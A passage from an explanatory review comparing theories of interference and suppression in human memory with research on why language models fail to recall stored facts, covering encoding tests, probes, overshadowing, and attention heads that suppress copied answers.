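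Testing recall with a new cue should distinguish blocking from suppression. If "orange" is only blocking recall of "banana" from the cue "fruit", people should have no trouble recalling "banana" from an unrelated cue such as "monkey". If the memory itself is weaker, they should do worse with any cue. Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, reported a form of forgetting that theories of association alone could not explain, and concluded that inhibition must be involved. Forgetting that persists with new cues, which psychologists call cue-independent forgetting, is the best-known argument for suppression.

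Critics reply that the new cues may not be independent. A person who sees "monkey" might think of fruit on the way to "banana" and run into the same obstruction. Noreen and MacLeod (2015), in *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, report that defenders of suppression have answered that such detours matter only when experimenters choose the cues carelessly. Noreen and MacLeod add that it is hard in practice to know when the cues are good enough.

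An experiment by Storm and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They asked people to retrieve category members from cues that no word fitted. People later had trouble recalling other words from those categories, even though the attempts had produced no answer that could grow stronger and block those words. I don't see how blocking could easily explain this.

A change of mental context could explain the forgetting, though. Trying to retrieve words may put people in a different frame of mind from studying them. At the test, the name of a practised category may then bring back the frame of mind they had during practice, when the unpractised words never appeared. Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2015), in *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting*, replied that a change of context between studying and restudying is not enough to cause forgetting.

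If suppression is a general ability, people who are good at it in one task should be good at it in others. Noreen and MacLeod gave 87 students two tests of memory suppression, along with the Stroop task and a task that required them to withhold a response. One memory test used the impossible cues, and the other told people to keep a learned word out of mind. Both produced forgetting, but students who forgot more in one did not tend to forget more in the other, and neither kind of forgetting was related to performance on the other two tasks. This is some evidence against a general ability, but not strong evidence, because each person's forgetting score is a difference between two recall scores, and such differences are often too noisy to reveal a modest correlation. Other researchers have found that both kinds of forgetting correlate with how well people can stop an action they have already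 begun.

Chu and colleagues did find a connection between Stroop performance and retrieval-induced forgetting. They compared the 18 people with the smallest Stroop costs and the 18 with the largest, using a recognition test, in which blocking should matter little. For the most common words, only the group with small Stroop costs showed retrieval-induced forgetting, which Chu and colleagues take as support for suppression. But the two groups recognised similar shares of the supposedly suppressed words, 61 per cent in the small-cost group and 64 per cent in the large-cost group. They differed mainly on the baseline words, which the small-cost group recognised 73 per cent of the time and the large-cost group 61 per cent, and those words always came from the same two categories. Chu and colleagues also treat a small Stroop cost as a sign of strong inhibition, although the network of Cohen and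 colleagues produces Stroop costs without a dedicated mechanism for suppression.

Brain recordings have not ended the dispute either. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, describe an experiment that placed competing memories in opposite halves of the brain. During retrieval, a rhythm that researchers associate with inhibition grew stronger over the half holding the competitor, and the increase predicted later forgetting. Nair and Reddy consider this consistent with suppression, but they note that such rhythms can have other causes and describe the mechanism as debated. The forgetting is well established, and suppression and blocking may both contribute to it. The impossible cues are probably the best evidence that blocking isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show that suppression is the only alternative.

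### Competition and suppression in language models

The same two claims are easy to confuse when applied to language models. A model's errors can meet the test for interference even if no part of the model suppresses competing associations.

The margin between two answers' logits cannot show whether one was suppressed, because raising one logit has the same effect on the margin as lowering the other. In the earlier toy case, the right answer has a logit of 4, the competitor 5 and eighteen bystanders 1 each. If a change to the prompt puts the right answer ahead by 1, it may have raised the right answer to 6 or lowered the competitor to 3, and the odds between the two are 2.7 to 1 in both cases. Comparing the competitor with a bystander distinguishes these cases. The competitor is still about 55 times as probable as any one bystander if the right answer rose, but only about 7 times as probable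 if the competitor fell.

A competitor's score can fall even without a suppressor. The model may have stopped drawing on whatever supported the competitor, much as the network of Cohen and colleagues leaves the word pathway at rest. Negative weights are not enough evidence of suppression either, since practically every neural network has them. Evidence for active suppression would be a component that lowers the competitor's score when the competitor is present, does little in a matched control without it, and whose ablation makes the score rise again. Researchers have found attention heads that lower the scores of particular tokens, but such a head can also work against the right answer, as one in Qwen2.5-3B seemed to do in the letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues.

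## How much models store but fail to produce

Interference requires some support for the right answer, so it can explain at most the share of factual errors that concern stored facts. That share appears to be high for the strongest models, although it depends a good deal on what researchers count as stored.

### Encoded facts and known facts

In February 2026 Calderon and colleagues published a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Outsiders can't inspect most of these models, so the researchers judged storage from behaviour. They gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, usually about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In another version, the same text ended with a question. Each model answered both versions eight times. If more than half of its answers to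 either version were right, they counted the fact as encoded, their word for stored.

To count as known, a fact had to pass a harder test without the passage. The model got two wordings of a direct question (who was the bassist?) and two of a reverse question (which band did Bobby Paterson help form?), and it had to get more than half its answers right on all four. Calderon and colleagues ran this test with and without thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They didn't allow thinking in the encoding test, because a model might then work out a fact that it had not stored. These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all the facts:

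| | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
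| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 and 34 per cent of the facts despite having encoded them, and thinking reduced this to 11 and 12 per cent. In stronger models, a larger share of the facts they do not know are encoded but not recalled. This share was 13 per cent in the smallest Gemma model and 87 per cent in Gemini-3-Pro.

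Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would encode 99 per cent of the facts and know 66 per cent, even though its storage and recall are equally good. Those figures are close to GPT-5's results. Tests on the same fact are not actually independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a gap of a third still doesn't mean that a model stores a third of the facts without being able to produce them.

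A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which require the same answer as the passage. Without the passage, GPT-5 answered both wordings correctly for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and missed at least one wording for the other 17 per cent or so. That is half the headline figure, but still about four times the share of facts that GPT-5 had not encoded at all.

The encoding test could also be too easy if the passage lets a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to pick facts that nobody could guess from the text, and the smallest Gemma model passed the test on only 14 per cent of them, so only a few passages can reveal the answer. A stronger model might still infer more from the same clues. The researchers could have measured how much more by testing facts too recent for the models to have learned, but they did not. They did raise the pass mark from 50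 to 99 per cent, and the strongest models still encoded nearly everything, which is more consistent than lucky guesses would be.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models failed to recall rare facts more often than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Competition from more common facts might explain this, but so might weak cues, since a model has probably seen a rare fact in fewer wordings.

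The models also did worse on reverse questions, a weakness called the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74 per cent of the facts it had encoded. When the models chose from four options, however, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better. They evidently had some link in both directions, which counts against the explanation that models learn a fact in only one.

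The models' ability to pick the right answer from a list doesn't show why they couldn't produce it unaided. Including the right answer in the list makes up for a weak cue. The list may also leave out the wrong answer that the model would otherwise have given, because another model wrote the wrong options without basing them on each tested model's errors. McCloskey and Zaragoza similarly left the misleading item out of their test.

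Rewording the questions made less difference than the weak-cue explanation might suggest. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that kept Wikipedia's phrases with conversational versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. But they compared overall success rates, which would stay the same if rewording fixed some answers and made as many others wrong.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

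Simhi and colleagues started instead with answers that a model could demonstrably produce. For each question, they showed the model three example questions and then collected six answers: its most probable one and five sampled with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing an answer only if all six were correct, and set aside questions it got right only some of the time. A guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right would almost never succeed six times in a row, so this definition of knowledge is not too generous.

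They then changed the prompt in four ways. In the first version they asked for factual, precise answers, and in the second they wrote in the voice of an invented character. The third was a story, with typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. In the fourth they put three false answers before the question. The models got 4 to 14 per cent of the known questions wrong with the first three prompts, and 11 to 24 per cent with the fourth. As described earlier, an instruction to be factual corrected a much larger share of these errors than of the errors on unknown questions.

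Some of these errors may come from the style of the response. The knowledge test looked for the exact wording of the expected answer in the first five tokens, and the repair test also stopped after five. A chatty prompt could lead a model to begin with a pleasantry and reach the limit before answering. The milder prompts are more informative about ordinary use than the one with false answers.

Different models mostly made different mistakes. Any two models both knew roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the questions that either knew. Among the questions both knew, they shared only 10 to 36 per cent of the errors that either made. If a few strong associations common to most training data caused these errors, the models should have missed more of the same questions. The errors may instead come from associations so close in strength that a small change in the prompt can change the answer, or from cues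 that work for one model but not another.

### Hidden knowledge

A model can also carry information about an answer that it almost never gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then scored every answer in several ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. For each score they calculated

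$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

One of their questions was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of these correctly, so $K$ was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

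On average, $K$ was 40 per cent higher for the probe than for the best external score. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465, so it estimated that the answer was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The probe's advantage was small when it chose among answers that the models had produced. It picked a right answer for 23.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 22.3 per cent for choosing the most probable answer.

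The probe may partly have learned what right answers look like. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible answer text match or outperform such probes in the usual experiments where models generate the answers. Gekhman and colleagues added right answers from a database, so these could differ in form from the sampled ones.

The same critique still found some hidden knowledge in a task that ruled out such clues. A model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output margin scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, both scores were close to chance. Models therefore probably hold information that their answers don't reveal, but the size of the gap in *Inside-Out* is uncertain.

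*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) comes closer to showing two answers in competition. It used one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second was often over 90 per cent accurate. The internal state therefore held information about both options at once. Interference requires this, but the finding doesn't establish interference, since a model about to give a wrong answer has to represent that answer somewhere.

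### Why thinking helps with single facts

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question needs no step-by-step reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts it had not encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. GPT-5 improved by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and by 12 on direct ones.

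Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for the improvement. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, accuracy was 20.6 per cent without thinking, 26.2 with this meaningless text and 27.9 with ordinary thinking. On another, the figures were 45.7, 55.4 and 56.9. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit came partly from the length.

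The second reason is that related facts help the model find the answer. Over repeated attempts, the filler text never did as well as real thinking. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collected the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from thinking. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

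Incorrect facts in the model's thinking make its final answer less likely to be right. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4 per cent of the time when at least one was false. Some of this difference probably arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

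The related facts work rather like the category names that Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students, which suggests that the original questions were weak cues. But the list of kings also rules out nine wrong answers, including the seventh king, so it may help by removing competitors. Neither explanation fits the filler as well, because it adds no cue and gives no reason to reject a wrong answer. Some failures of recall may come from too little computation before the model answers.

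Telling a model to think step by step improves its recall much less than training does. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that the instruction raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by only 1.1 percentage points, while reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its reasoning led to a correct answer raised it by 9.9. Reinforcement learning also raised recall by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, but by only 0.6 on the harder SimpleQA.

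### Improving recall without thinking

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to models that had to answer immediately, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not improve by learning the tested facts during training. Accuracy still rose by about 27 per cent in relative terms. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30 to 46 per cent on Natural Questions.

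Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Training corrected about 52 per cent of the questions that a model had first got wrong but whose right answer appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples. When the right answer never appeared, training corrected 6 to 13 per cent. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce. It did not consistently improve results on SimpleQA, where the models scored around 4 or 5 per cent before training.

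The researchers describe the recovered answers as suppressed, but they measured only low probability, which can occur without anything suppressing the answer. An answer that never appears in 128 samples also may not be especially hard to elicit. An answer with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 128 more than a quarter of the time.

### Lucky guesses

A model can also produce the right answer repeatedly without having stored it. In the ignorance version of the earlier toy case, the right answer was no better supported than 18 other candidates and had a probability of 0.014. It would still have an 83 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples, and a 97 per cent chance in 256. Many real questions have more than twenty plausible answers, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but questions about years or countries often don't. Yang and colleagues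 say that their sampling measure is not meant to prove that a model has stored a fact.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model responds correctly under any tested condition. Each added condition makes this criterion easier to meet. A model with a 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly has a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in twenty independent attempts. Such a criterion needs either a control for guessing or a requirement that the model be consistently right, as in the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues.

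*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the loosest definition, counting an answer as stored if it appears among the model's most probable next tokens. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B had the right answer in first place for 17.2 per cent of questions, in the top five for 57.9 per cent and in the top 100 for around 90 per cent. But a token counted as a match if it shared any three consecutive letters with the answer, so "King" would match "Washington" because both contain "ing". The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how much the model has stored.

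Tao and colleagues' prompt allowed the models to answer "unsure". When they blocked this response, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on questions about the best-known subjects rose from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent. Most other models gained less. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many abstentions became wrong answers, but guessing can't easily explain a gain of nearly 12 points on open-ended questions. For some of these questions, the model could produce a right answer but had scored "unsure" higher.

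### Stored answers and competitors

Even on the stricter definitions, missing knowledge probably explains only a minority of the errors that the strongest models make on Wikipedia facts. It could explain many more errors on obscure subjects, and it clearly explains most errors in the smallest models. However, weak cues could produce nearly all of these results, so a large number of recall failures is not evidence of much interference.

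In the toy case, suppose a passage from Wikipedia adds 3 to the right answer's logit and changes nothing else. In the weak-cue version, that logit rises from 1 to 4, and the right answer becomes the most probable, with a probability of 0.51. In the interference version, it rises from 4 to 7, overtaking the competitor's 5, and the right answer's probability reaches 0.85. A model would pass the encoding test in both cases. Thinking and reinforcement learning can likewise help by strengthening the right answer, whether or not it had a strong competitor. To tell a weak cue from interference, researchers would have to weaken the competitor without changing the cue for the right answer.

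The Volvo B58 is a good candidate for this test because the bus shares its name with a BMW engine, which could explain the wrong answer. Researchers could ask the same model who makes another Volvo bus, one with a name that BMW doesn't use for an engine. If the model answered Volvo, and it knew both buses about equally well, the shared name would be the likely cause of the original error. Gekhman and colleagues did not try this in *Inside-Out*.

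In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models from four companies had to choose between the two names, and answered separate questions that tested whether they knew the relevant facts. Depending on the model and its settings, they chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37 per cent of 2,925 questions, including many where they had answered the separate questions correctly. Difficulty in recalling the right name can't explain these errors, because the name was in the prompt. But the models may have failed to combine facts they knew individually, which would look the same as interference unless the researchers also weakened the association that favoured the wrong scientist.

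## Frequent facts that displace rarer facts and new information

Some facts appear in training text far more often than others, so a model's associations differ greatly in strength. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied questions that combine a common condition with a rarer one. They tested OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. When asked to list outstanding male nurses, OLMo included a soccer player and a woman. Female nurses appeared in its training text about 22 times as often as male ones.

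Zhang and colleagues call this kind of error knowledge overshadowing. If $A$ is the common condition (being a nurse) and $B$ is the rarer one (being male), $A$ overshadows $B$ when

$$P(y \mid A, B) \approx P(y \mid A)$$

so that the model answers as if $B$ were not in the question. This can happen even if all the training text is true, because the model joins part of one fact to part of another.

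The OLMo examples don't reveal whether the model had stored the rarer fact. For AI scientists, the researchers counted 431 mentions of men and none of women. A model that had never read about women in the field would name men out of plain ignorance. (OLMo did name Fei-Fei Li before going on to Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, so the count probably missed something.)

### A law for the error rate

The same team then tried to predict how often overshadowing happens. For Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the solution was to train models from scratch on sentences of random tokens, which let the researchers control exactly how often each fact appeared. The sentences came in groups that shared some tokens. An English equivalent is "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", which share "Happy" and differ in the word that determines the ending. If "Happy New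 Year" is much more common in training, the model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The error rate is

$$R = \frac{P(\text{Year} \mid \text{Happy Groundhog})}{P(\text{Year} \mid \text{Happy New})}$$

The denominator allows for models that have not fully learned even the common fact.

The researchers varied one of three quantities at a time. Relative popularity, $r$, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones. Relative length, $L$, is the length of the shared and distinguishing tokens together, divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens alone. Model size, $S$, is the number of parameters. In each case the error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

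$$R = \alpha \log\frac{r}{r_0}, \qquad R = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_0}, \qquad R = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_0}$$

The slopes $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and the values $r_0$, $L_0$ and $S_0$, at which each line reaches zero, come from fitting the data. Doubling a quantity adds the same amount to the error rate whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100.

The paper's main example is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". The distinguishing word is "singer", and the other six words would also fit a prompt about a politician. The relative length is therefore $(6+1)/1 = 7$. Adding seven words unrelated to singing would raise it to 14 and increase the predicted error rate by $\beta \log 2$. Another 14 such words would raise it to 28 and increase the predicted error rate by the same amount again. GPT-4o made a mistake of this kind about Schrödinger's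 cat. When the prompt said that the cat was dead when it went into the box, GPT-4o put the chance of it being alive at zero, but when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", it put the chance at 50 per cent.

To see whether the law held for ordinary language, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on invented facts. The lines fitted to random tokens predicted the new error rates to within an average of 8 per cent of the true value, or about 4 points on a rate of 50 per cent. In one task, they trained models on many versions of "8 is less than 11" and a few of "9.8 is greater than 9.11", a comparison that some public models get wrong.

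The team's 2024 experiments give a sense of how well a logarithmic line fits. These are the error rates for Llama-2-7B, in per cent:

| Common to rarer statements | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of an event | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Time of an event | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Random tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

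For places, a line through the first and last values predicts 60.4 and 67.4 per cent for the two values between them, very close to the actual rates. For times, a line drawn the same way predicts 55.6 and 63.0 per cent, 4 to 5 points too high. With random tokens the rate reaches the maximum of 100 per cent, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

The evidence on model size is weaker. In the same 2024 experiments, error rates on random tokens averaged 77 to 79 per cent for four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 82 per cent for the one with 2.8 billion. Larger models from other families made more errors, but those models also differ in design and earlier training.

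### How overshadowing develops during training

An error rate measured at the end of training doesn't show how the errors arose. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained four Pythia models on similar random sentences and tested them after every pass through the data. The rate of overshadowing often rose to nearly 100 per cent early in training and eventually fell to zero.

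Huang and colleagues explain this by how much the rarer statements contribute to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a group has five common statements and one rarer one, and the model starts out equally bad at all six. The rarer statement contributes only a sixth of the loss, so the quickest way to reduce the total is to learn the common answer and give it every time. Once the model has learned the common statements, most of the remaining loss comes from the rarer one, and the model starts to learn it too.

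Overshadowing began earlier in larger models, but they also recovered from it faster. A larger model can therefore make more of these errors than a smaller one at one point in training and fewer later, which limits what the law can predict from size alone. Recovery took longer with more training data because there were more rare statements to learn. This may be why overshadowing persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, although nobody has tracked it this way throughout the training of such a model.

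As errors fell, attention heads also appeared that gave the distinguishing token more than a fifth of their attention, though it made up only a fifth of the prompt. When errors rose, some of these heads disappeared. In one case, the logit lens showed the right answer overtaking the common one at the layer where such a head was active.

These errors probably come from ignorance at first and from interference later in training. At the peak, nothing in a model that ignores the distinguishing token favors the rarer answer over any other. During recovery, the rarer answer may have gained support, but not yet enough to become the output. Huang and colleagues got right answers from a partly trained model by cutting connections to heads that paid little attention to the distinguishing token, which suggests that the model had already learned some of these answers. However, they describe selected cases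 and do not report how often this worked.

### Words that occur together

A model can also learn that two words go together without learning how they are related. Kang and Choi (2023) found that models may give Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" and "Canada" often appear together. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) examined how this affects the learning of new facts.

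Researchers invented countries, capitals and animals that the capitals were famous for, then fine-tuned models on text that stated each fact either directly, in ten different wordings, or indirectly. For example, to convey indirectly that Paris is the capital of France, a passage would give Paris, London and Rome a colour each and then say that the capital of France has the colour given to Paris. All three cities appear equally often with France, so a model can't learn which one is the capital by counting which words occur together.

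After training on direct statements, models gave the right capital a high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is", but gave it nearly the same probability after "is not". Models trained on indirect statements distinguished the two. They also did much better on questions that required more than repeating a fact, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. For Llama-3-8B, the percentages of right answers were:

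| Training | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Direct statements, with a reset and retraining | 100 | 71.3 | 51.2 |
| Indirect statements | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |

The reset in the middle row relies on the model storing the two kinds of learning mostly in different layers. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the fine-tuning changes a few layers at a time, they found that word co-occurrence depended mainly on the middle layers, while the facts that models could reason with depended on the lowest third. They therefore trained a model on direct statements, returned the upper two thirds of its layers to their original state, and trained it again on the same text. Before the reset, the model had predicted the text so well from co-occurrence that little loss was left to learn from. The reset brought the loss back,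 and the lower layers kept learning. Training only the lower layers from the start did not help, because they then learned the co-occurrence themselves.

Undoing the changes in the middle layers had no effect by itself on multiple-choice answers. The answers improved only with further training, so the model had not learned the fact properly. If it had already learned the fact well and co-occurrence was only blocking recall, removing the co-occurrence association should have improved the answers immediately. Competition during training can therefore keep a model from learning a fact properly, and removing the competing association afterwards will not fix that.

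### Fan effects in models

Frequent items might also compete because they have many links, as in the fan effect that slows people's recognition of facts. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) adapted Anderson's experiment by putting 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio" in a prompt. They asked whether a given person was in a given place, and used the probability of the answer in place of reaction time.

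When a person-place pairing was not in the list, Mistral and SOLAR were less confident in answering "absent" if the person appeared in more sentences, but SOLAR was more confident if the place appeared in more sentences. When the pairing was in the list, the number of sentences made no reliable difference, whereas people show the effect in both cases. In a related test, the two models were less sure that a bird was missing from a list if it was typical, such as a robin, than if it was unusual. Four other models, including Llama-3, showed no significant effect in that test.

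These results are weak evidence of competition between memories. The list was in the prompt, so the models could look up a pairing instead of recalling it, and a familiar word may make "present" a more likely answer. Roberts and colleagues also excluded low-probability answers using cut-offs they chose after looking at the data, and they say it is unclear whether the effect causes any failures of recall.

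### Memorised facts against the prompt

A frequent fact can also compete with new information. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 prompts by combining 248 countries with one another's capitals. Pythia and GPT-2 models were more likely to answer with the memorised capital if the country appeared often in the training text. The models were less likely to repeat the false capital if that city appeared often, perhaps because they associated it more strongly with its own country. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorised answer more often.

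It is not obvious which answer is right in this experiment, because a user might write the false statement by mistake or might want the model to accept it for the sake of a story. Whether an answer counts as interference depends on why the user wrote the statement.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Larger models still tended to favour memorised answers, but the effect of frequency was less general. It appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

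Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models were trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts well, or that general word frequencies are a poor guide to what was in their training data. A simpler explanation may be that there was almost no variation for frequency to explain, since the two models gave the memorised capital 0.0 and 2.1 per cent of the time with this form of question. When the question was replaced by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", both gave the memorised capital about 95 per cent of the time, so the low rates are weak evidence of what the models had stored.

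Training after the main stage had no consistent effect either. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

The researchers also asked for each fact without a false statement, which helps to separate competition from ignorance. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the books' authors, so they had no memorised answer to give. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85 per cent or more of the capitals and official languages right, so their memorised answers were usually available to compete.

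Strengthening the competitor had a large effect. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model preferred it to the real one in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. Saying instead that London is *not* the capital made little difference to the smallest Pythia model, but reduced the largest model's preference for the false capital by 42 percentage points. The smallest model seems to have responded mostly to the presence of the city's name.

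### Attention heads that suppress copying

When a model gives a memorised fact instead of the answer in the prompt, it may have raised the fact's score or lowered the score of the prompt's answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that the model lowers the score of the prompt's answer. The study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the answer copied from the prompt ("Google" in this example) 96 per cent of the time.

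Two attention heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70 per cent of all head contributions favouring the memorised answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers ablated both heads, the share of memorised answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the copied word by five, the share rose to 50 per cent. Strengthening three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent.

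Two replications in 2025 confirmed the main measurements. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2. The model mostly went on copying, so the effect is specific to the two heads. But the researchers disputed that these heads favour facts. When the prompt contained the true statement, strengthening the two heads made GPT-2 less likely to repeat it, and at ten times the normal attention it gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time. The heads appear to discourage copying whether or not the copied word is right, as McDougall and colleagues had already found for one of them.

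In many cases, apparent recall was also a form of copying. In 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". When Campregher and colleagues strengthened the heads tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 per cent of these prompts but in only 23 per cent of the others. In 45 per cent of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the copied one. Lowering the competing answer's score often led to a third answer, which suggests that the true one had little support.

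Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a likely reason. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings still held after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly. In the newer Llama-3.1-8B, however, many attention heads shared the role of favouring the memorised answer. Both replications found that the effect of individual heads depends on the subject matter.

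The two GPT-2 heads are a fairly good example of active suppression, since they lower the score of a particular word and the model copies more without them. But they leave the stored associations unchanged, unlike the lasting suppression that some psychologists propose for retrieval-induced forgetting. They also lower the score of a copied word even when it is the right answer. When OLMo was asked for male nurses and named a woman, her name came from its training. The heads could not have prevented that error, because they act on words already in the prompt.

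## Earlier statements in a prompt that intrude on later ones

When the right answer is in the prompt, a model's error is much less likely to come from missing information. For example, a conversation might set a meeting for two o'clock and later move it to three, and the model might still answer "two". This error resembles proactive interference in people, where older learning gets in the way of newer learning.

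### A stream of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test from such updates. Each prompt assigns a series of values to each of several categories. Visual art, for example, is first Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape. Updates to different categories are randomly interleaved, and the prompt ends with a request for each category's current value.

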